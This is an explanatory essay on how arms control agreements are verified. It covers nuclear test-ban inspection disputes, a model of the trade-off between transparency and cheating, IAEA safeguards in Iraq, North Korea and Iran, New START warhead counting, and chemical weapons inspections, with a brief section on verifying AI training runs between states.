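No verification system catches every violation, so negotiators have had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Under this standard, a violation may go undetected if it is too small to matter militarily. Verification also helps by making cheating more complicated and expensive, even when it catches no one.

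"Adequate" and "effective" verification have meant different things. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass traced "adequate" verification to the 1960s and 1970s, when many strategists thought that a few more missiles made no difference between states that already had thousands. By the 1980s American officials preferred "effective" verification, and they saw some value in even a slight superiority. Krass thought that arguments about verification were often arguments about whether arms control was a good idea, and he concluded that the only workable standard was timely detection of significant violations.

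That standard is much harder to meet when one actor could harm everyone. Ten hidden warheads do not change the balance when each side has thousands, but even a very small hidden pathogen programme matters. Other states also could not "offset" the threat by building the same thing, since a second programme would add to the danger.

### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute about adequate verification concerned a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 and began to negotiate a permanent ban. Sensors could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space quite reliably. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they looked like earthquakes on a seismograph. James Goodby, who worked on the talks for the American arms control agency, writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that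 seismographs might miss a small explosion in a large cavern altogether.

The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the Americans usually asked for 20 visits a year, to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three, and from late 1961 they offered none.

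In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three inspections, believing that the Americans had already agreed. The misunderstanding arose from two informal conversations without an interpreter, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Soviets thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. President Kennedy turned the offer down. Goodby thinks the Senate would never have approved so few inspections soon after the government had asked for twenty. Khrushchev, who had taken a political risk at home, was deeply offended.

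In February 1963 the Americans reduced their demand to seven inspections, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and Kennedy privately considered six or even five. Western negotiators had also offered to accept fewer inspections if each was more thorough, but the Soviets would discuss only the number.

One could conclude little from the two numbers alone. If 20 visits would cover 20 per cent of unidentified tremors, there are about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, their chances of visiting the site of a secret test would be as follows.

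| Inspections a year | One secret test | At least one of ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so their chances would have been better than this. Even so, neither three nor seven visits would reliably have caught a single test, though either number would have made a long series of tests risky. Whether that was enough depended on how much a state could learn from one or two tests, and on how dangerous it would be to have no treaty. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that the Soviets might cheat but argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty.

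Khrushchev objected to having any inspectors in the Soviet Union. He explained in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July 1963 he withdrew the offer of two or three visits. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and needed no inspections. Both superpowers routinely went on testing underground.

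### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Khrushchev's fear is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspectors who check one weapon may learn where other weapons are, how good they are, or how few there are. An agreement has to reveal enough to assure the monitoring state that the other is complying, but not so much that the monitoring state gains by exploiting what it learns.

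In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. In each period, a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability s. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability t. Avoiding an arms race or a war saves the two states R between them, which is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. New weapons would be worth M to the arming state, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the arming state complies if

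[s + t(1 − s)]R ≥ sM − k.

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, either because the other state detects the effort or because the effort succeeds and the new weapons become known. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. As an invented example, let R = 20, M = 50 and k = 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the chance of detection must be at least 11 per cent. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the chance of detection must be at least 31 per cent. A larger M also raises the chance of detection required. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when nobody else has any.

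This sets a minimum for openness. If openness revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never need to be perfect. But openness usually reveals other things, so there is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that maximum corresponds to a detection chance of 25 per cent, only the slower of the two arming states above can find an acceptable deal.

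Coe and Vaynman support the model with three sets of cases:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded Saddam. That office had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to look there. The United States was meanwhile trying to overthrow Saddam, and its Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had placed people in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.
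- **The great powers between the world wars.** Treaties limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections. Britain refused them because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were.
- **The Cold War.** The superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could count by satellite. An exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they signed only after replacing a proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" with narrower ones.

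The Iraqi case is the most persuasive, because recordings of Saddam's meetings show that the participants worried that inspections would endanger their security. It was also a false alarm with enormous consequences, in which a state's refusal to give inspectors access looked the same whether it was hiding weapons or protecting its leader. The Soviet case is less clear, because Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections partly after concluding that their generals had been using secrecy to cover up waste and incompetence. Claims that inspections endanger security may thus be sincere, mistaken or an excuse, and case studies cannot show how often each is true.

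### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

The severity of this trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two properties that matter. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It is high when the two look different, are developed separately, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and if integration is high, they also learn more about things beyond what they are checking.

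| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements, with no inspections or limited ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. They judge that 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. These counts overstate the theory's success. Vaynman and Volpe graded both the technologies and the outcomes, and they counted some cases as support although there may have been little demand for an agreement. For example, states have never agreed to limit military motor vehicles, but there could be reasons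 for this other than the difficulty of telling military lorries from civilian ones.

The technologies that changed category are better evidence. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles still shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections. Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans could not think of a way to prove it was harmless.

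Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the missile agreement to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence reports from 1971 stressed visible differences between the rockets. Both factors probably helped, which suggests that states can either improve their sensors or agree to keep permitted and forbidden activities physically separate so that ordinary sensors are enough.

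### Showing compliance and little else

A state can also let inspectors in but control what they see. Under managed access, the host may cover unrelated equipment, keep visitors to an agreed route or limit how long they stay, but it must then find another way to answer their questions. Older agreements set similar limits. Inspectors under the 1953 Korean armistice could count weapons only at designated ports, and inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set number of years. Limiting access lowers the risk to the host but leaves places where a cheat can hide things.

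Some verification devices release only a yes-or-no answer. For the 1987 treaty, American engineers devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but did not reveal the technical details of any other missile. The host fears that such a device secretly records more than it shows, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to hide violations. Engineers designing confidential checks on AI chips face the same two problems.

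Another solution is to give full access to a neutral body that reports only whether the state complies. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but the state must believe that its rivals cannot infiltrate the body, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

AI could help verifiers by extracting more from satellite images and sensor readings without anyone entering a building, but a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, warns that this analysis would also reveal more of what states want to keep secret. The article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a set amount of computing. A training cluster is a large industrial site that uses a lot of electricity, so it is easier to find than a small laboratory. But it may serve commercial, scientific and military users at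 once, so it falls somewhere between missiles and biotechnology in how hard it is to verify. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic, and expect attempts to control military AI to fail because it will be both widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian AI.

A single report that a group of chips stayed below the limit reveals almost nothing, but a year of such reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. A rival could combine them with data on electricity use, hiring and publications to estimate when the laboratory's next model will be ready. If the two sides respond by making the reports vaguer, more doubt remains about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can demand more intrusive checks.

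The article's remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected party can check for itself what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The article also has no measurements to show whether better analysis would help or hurt on balance. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lets inspectors reach the necessary chance of detection with less access, but it also lowers the amount of access that is safe to give, so it makes an agreement easier only if the first effect is larger.

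The choice is harder because a rival can store reports now and study them later with better AI. Deleting the reports quickly would reduce that danger, but inspectors could then no longer consult them when a new suspicion arose.

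## What have nuclear inspectors found and missed?

The longest record of verification in practice is for nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025.

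A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235 by isotope. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and bomb designers prefer about 90, so a state has to enrich the uranium, usually in centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel during use, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically. Making either material takes special plants and usually years of work, so inspectors monitor the material and the plants rather than looking for bombs.

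### From declaration to yearly conclusion

Safeguards begin with the state's own figures. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, explains in NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a national authority measures the nuclear material that sites receive, produce, ship and lose, and the state then declares its material and facilities to the agency. Inspectors check the figures much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. For each period they calculate

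material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If a store of nuclear material starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg. If inspectors measure 547 kg, either 3 kg is missing or a measurement is wrong.

Measurement error makes this method weak at very large plants. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the theft would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or about 263 kg, which is enough for dozens of bombs. The agency therefore balances the accounts of such plants more often and adds other checks.

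Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves in and out of a store. As long as both are intact, the agency has what it calls "continuity of knowledge", and inspectors can rely on earlier measurements instead of weighing everything again. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the tiny particles shed by plants that handle uranium or plutonium. A laboratory can tell from a few of these particles how highly enriched the uranium is. Most inspections are routine, but the agency can request a special inspection if the routine ones leave it with too little information.

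The agency measures losses of nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should notice that this much is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
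| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

In the first two rows, a state that had prepared everything else could finish making parts before the next monthly check. The goals are thus a compromise between the breakout time and the number of visits the agency can afford.

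The IAEA reaches a conclusion on each state about once a year. Its analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state has declared, what inspectors have found, and what the agency can learn from other sources, such as scientific papers, trade news or other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). To go unnoticed, a false declaration must be consistent with all three.

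In 2024, the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. The agency reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had declared little or no nuclear material and still used an outdated agreement that excuses them from most checks.

The agency has a modest budget and staff for this work. IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or about €130,000 per site. Member states kept the budget at its 2025 level without adjusting for inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. The agency has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

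### Iraq before 1991

Accounting can show that declared material has gone missing, but not that a state has material it never declared. If a state buys uranium in secret and enriches it at a secret plant, that uranium never enters the accounts, so they still balance.

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and as late as November 1990 they found all the declared fuel in place. But since about 1982, Iraqi scientists had been working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. They used calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had built during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Inspectors visited only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, so they never entered those buildings. Iraq went on to build a production plant at Tarmiya, experiment with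 centrifuges and work on the design of a bomb.

The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about the calutrons, and American aircraft and satellites spotted the magnets as Iraqi crews moved them. In June inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July, about nine years after it had begun. Western intelligence agencies had also missed most of it.

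Iraq had made very little enriched uranium by then, but it had also planned a quicker way to get a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it prepared to seize the highly enriched fuel under safeguards at Tuwaitha and make a single bomb before inspectors could detect the loss. Bombing interrupted the work. Inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Inspectors would probably have found the fuel missing at their next visit, though perhaps not in time to stop Iraq from making the bomb.

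### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. That is about 1 per cent of a significant quantity.

Inspectors took wipe samples and waste samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was reprocessed. After one year, 4.7 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed, after two years 9.2 per cent and after three years 13.5 per cent. The Yongbyon samples had several different ages, which pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from that in the plutonium North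 Korea had shown the inspectors, although the two should have matched if they came from the same fuel.

The agency made this discovery itself, within months of its first inspection and three years after the earliest undeclared reprocessing. But the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium weighed grams or kilograms. To find out, inspectors needed to examine the waste from the earlier reprocessing. The United States gave the agency satellite photographs of two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold such waste and that North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused. In April the agency's board reported to the Security Council that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material.

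North Korea seems to have underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from a few particles. But inspectors could collect the samples only because North Korea had declared the reprocessing plant and let them in.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Iraq's secret programme led the agency to seek wider powers, some of which needed no new treaty. From 1992 the agency asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, whereas the earlier rule had required a report only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Environmental sampling became routine a few years later.

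Other powers required a separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose standard text the agency's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare

- uranium mines
- research on the production of nuclear material, even if the research uses none
- workshops that make centrifuge parts
- every building on a nuclear site
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment.

Inspectors can then ask to visit such places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also take samples elsewhere to settle a question about undeclared activity. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered, or lie about them and risk a visit the next day.

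In 2004, in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea revealed that scientists at a government laboratory had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The protocol helped bring out this embarrassing fact, but South Korea did not want to deny it. Finding a weapons programme that a state is trying to hide is much harder.

The protocol also allows the agency to draw a broader yearly conclusion. The agency usually concludes only that a country's *declared* material has stayed in peaceful use, but if the country has joined the protocol and the agency finds no sign of undeclared activity, it may conclude this about *all* nuclear material there. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, reported in June 2026 that 75 states had received the broader conclusion and that the agency was still evaluating 63 others. Joining the protocol is voluntary,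 however, and even under it inspectors need some reason to look in a particular place.

### Iran's undeclared sites

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group may have got its information from a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and found a small enrichment plant close to operation, next to underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran later admitted that it had worked on centrifuges since 1985, so the agency had missed the programme for some 18 years.

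Iran had applied the old 180-day rule, so building the halls in secret did not by itself break its agreement. It broke the agreement by secretly using nuclear material, including uranium imported from China in 1991, some of which it fed into test centrifuges. Inspectors established this largely by sampling. At a workshop in Tehran, Iran delayed them for months and renovated the building, but their sampling cloths still picked up particles of enriched uranium. Some particles found in Iran turned out to have arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, so even a very sensitive test needed careful interpretation.

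Foreign intelligence services supplied the next disclosures. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, where work had begun about three years earlier. Iran had told the agency about the plant a few days before the announcement, apparently because it had learned that the three governments knew. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad as a store for nuclear equipment. Satellite photographs showed Iran clearing the site, but inspectors who took samples there in 2019 still found particles of processed uranium.

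IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a long assessment completed in May 2025, linked Turquzabad and two other undeclared places to an organised nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. Sampling had uncovered activities from roughly two decades before. Such findings help to establish a state's record, but they come far too late to meet a one-month detection goal. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

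In Iraq and Iran, but not in North Korea, the first evidence of the main secret sites came from defectors, exiles and spies, and inspectors then confirmed and extended it. This record understates what safeguards achieve, because nobody can count the governments they deterred from cheating. It also suggests that safeguards discourage governments from diverting material from declared sites, which would otherwise be the easiest route to a bomb. Iraq and Iran both had declared sites, yet each spent years building separate plants rather than secretly taking a bomb's worth of material from the monitored ones.

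### What nobody has verified since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it nine days later. The inspectors had left Iran by the end of the month. Some returned in the autumn, and in November the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the undamaged sites. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, in June and again in September.

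They have not entered any of the sites bombed in 2025. On 19 November 2026, as Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency's reports list several things that it can no longer verify:

- **Highly enriched uranium.** Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began. According to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it.
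- **Less enriched uranium.** The agency has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg, a figure given in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.
- **Centrifuges.** Inspectors have not seen the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021, when Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The agency does not know how many Iran has.
- **A new enrichment plant at Isfahan.** Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day the board found it in non-compliance. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, when the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports.

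Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026 nobody had checked the material for 17 months.

Satellite photographs are the agency's main substitute for visits. They can show damaged buildings and traffic, such as the regular traffic seen early in 2026 at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of this uranium, but not what is inside a tunnel or a lorry. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the agency's report that month gave no information about other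 possible locations, such as Fordow and the tunnels near Natanz.

None of this is evidence that Iran has made a bomb or moved the uranium to a secret plant. In November 2026 the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That finding concerns what inspectors know and does not show that any material was diverted. If inspectors returned, they would have to find and measure everything again, because the chain of seals and camera records has broken. Any shortfall might be uranium that Iran had hidden or that the bombing had buried or scattered.

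Iran has told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb Iranian nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also objects to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and wants assurances that the agency will keep Iranian information confidential. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has promised to do so and proposed a gradual return of inspectors. As with Iraq before 2003, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is protecting itself or hiding something.

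### Counting missiles instead of kilograms

Inspectors had an easier task under the treaties between the United States and Russia. These limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large, take years to build and mostly sit at known bases, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium would fit in a shopping bag. Each country could also count the other's silos and submarines by satellite without permission, and since 1972 the two had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A false declaration of missile numbers would therefore have been hard to keep up.

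New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last of these treaties. According to NTI, each side could have up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. The two governments exchanged full lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Every missile had its own identification number. Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice.

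Inspectors were most useful for counting the warheads on a missile, which satellites could not do. At a base, they chose one missile from the host's list. The host opened its nose, covered the warheads with cloth or hard shrouds to hide their design, and let the inspectors count them. The treaty used a simpler rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead however many it could carry.

Ten of the 18 yearly inspections could cover deployed forces. If one side had secretly put extra warheads on 5 per cent of its missiles, inspectors checking ten random missiles a year would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 79 per cent chance within three years. Cheating on only a few missiles would probably have gone unnoticed, but it would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals of this size. Random checks worked because the list of missiles was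 nearly complete. Iraq's declared list left out its calutrons, so inspectors could have checked every item on it without finding them.

Monitoring under New START ended well before the treaty did. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, the two sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped sending data, citing the war in Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections.

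New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026), President Trump wanted a new treaty rather than an extension and called the old one badly negotiated and "grossly violated". Negotiators had discussed continuing to observe its limits informally, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that neither president had agreed to this and that nobody had said whether it would include verification. Later that month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits.

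Satellites and other national intelligence still work well for monitoring silos, submarines and bombers, but the European Leadership Network warns that they are becoming less reliable for deployed warheads. Both countries keep spare warheads in storage and could load them onto existing missiles, where inspectors no longer count them.

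## Why are chemical weapons inspected and biological weapons not?

Inspectors could count missiles because missiles are large and distinctive. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to identify because they are made with much the same equipment and materials as pesticides, plastics, medicines and vaccines. Two treaties ban these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with a staff of roughly 500. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and an office of four people in Geneva.

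### Schedules, declarations and visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It forbids states to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and it counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one. Chlorine, which cities use to purify water, therefore counts as a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town.

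Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three "schedules". WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as toxic, with little or no peaceful purpose. The rules are looser for chemicals with more peaceful uses.

| Group | What it contains | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin, mustard gas | A state may hold at most one tonne in all, for research, medicine or protection |
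| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial uses that could also serve as weapons or ingredients | States declare plants that handle more than a set amount, from 1 kg to 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a weapon in the First World War and now an ingredient of plastics | States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Products of ordinary factories that a state might convert | States declare plants that make more than about 200 tonnes a year |

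Each government collects the figures from its own companies and declares them. Inspectors then visit some of the plants, compare the records with the equipment and stocks, and may take samples. In 2015 the OPCW reported 241 industry inspections a year across more than 80 countries. States had declared about 5,400 industrial sites by then, so inspectors could reach fewer than one in twenty each year. They went more often to plants that handled the more dangerous chemicals.

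Chemical companies accepted these visits, and many lobbied for the treaty. They had helped design the inspections and did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also stood to lose business if their country stayed out, because the treaty, like the ozone agreement, bans members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. The ban covers Schedule 1 chemicals and, since 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals. American manufacturers warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

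### Destroying the declared stockpiles

States that had chemical weapons had to declare and destroy them. Inspectors counted and sealed the stocks, and stayed at the destruction plants while they ran. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

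Destroying the declared stockpiles took much longer than the ten years the treaty allowed. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, as Chemistry World reported. No other treaty has eliminated so large an arsenal under inspection. But inspectors could verify the destruction of only those weapons that states had declared.

Britain accuses Russia of keeping or making chemical weapons that it did not declare. In FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British government blames Russia for poisoning people in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 with Novichok, a family of nerve agents. Russia denies the accusations. It never declared any Novichok, and the parties added these agents to Schedule 1 only after the attack in England. A system designed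 to find stocks large enough for a battlefield is unlikely to detect the very small amount needed for an assassination.

### The inspection that nobody requests

Under the treaty, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over access, but it has to let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

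No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish or malicious and might face a demand for an inspection in return. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have used this power in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. Because the power has gone unused for so long, governments would treat a request as an extreme step, which makes it harder to request one. The power may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

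### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American airstrikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. From 2014, inspectors found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and traces of chemicals that Syria had not mentioned. The government of Bashar al-Assad repeatedly amended its account without resolving these discrepancies. Its forces also went on using sarin and chlorine, according to OPCW investigators, and in 2021 the other parties suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

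Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Between March 2025 and early 2026, the inspectors visited 20 locations, took 19 samples and received more than 50,000 pages of documents (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in Ghouta. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects there are about 100 more (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). If all the suspected sites are confirmed, the original declaration covered only about a fifth of the total.

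In June the new government declared a production plant and two stores that Assad had concealed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, which were empty casings according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. By then, only 7 of the 26 open questions about the declaration had been settled.

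The inspectors realised early on that the declaration was wrong and said so for a decade, but they could not end the cheating, or find the hidden bombs until the government that had hidden them fell. Even so, destroying 1,300 tonnes left Assad with far less to use. Such partial success is worthwhile when the harm depends on the amount, but it would be worth much less against a contagious pathogen.

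### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and had 189 parties in September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). It forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with weapons to deliver them. Vaccine research and defence against biological attack remain legal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons.

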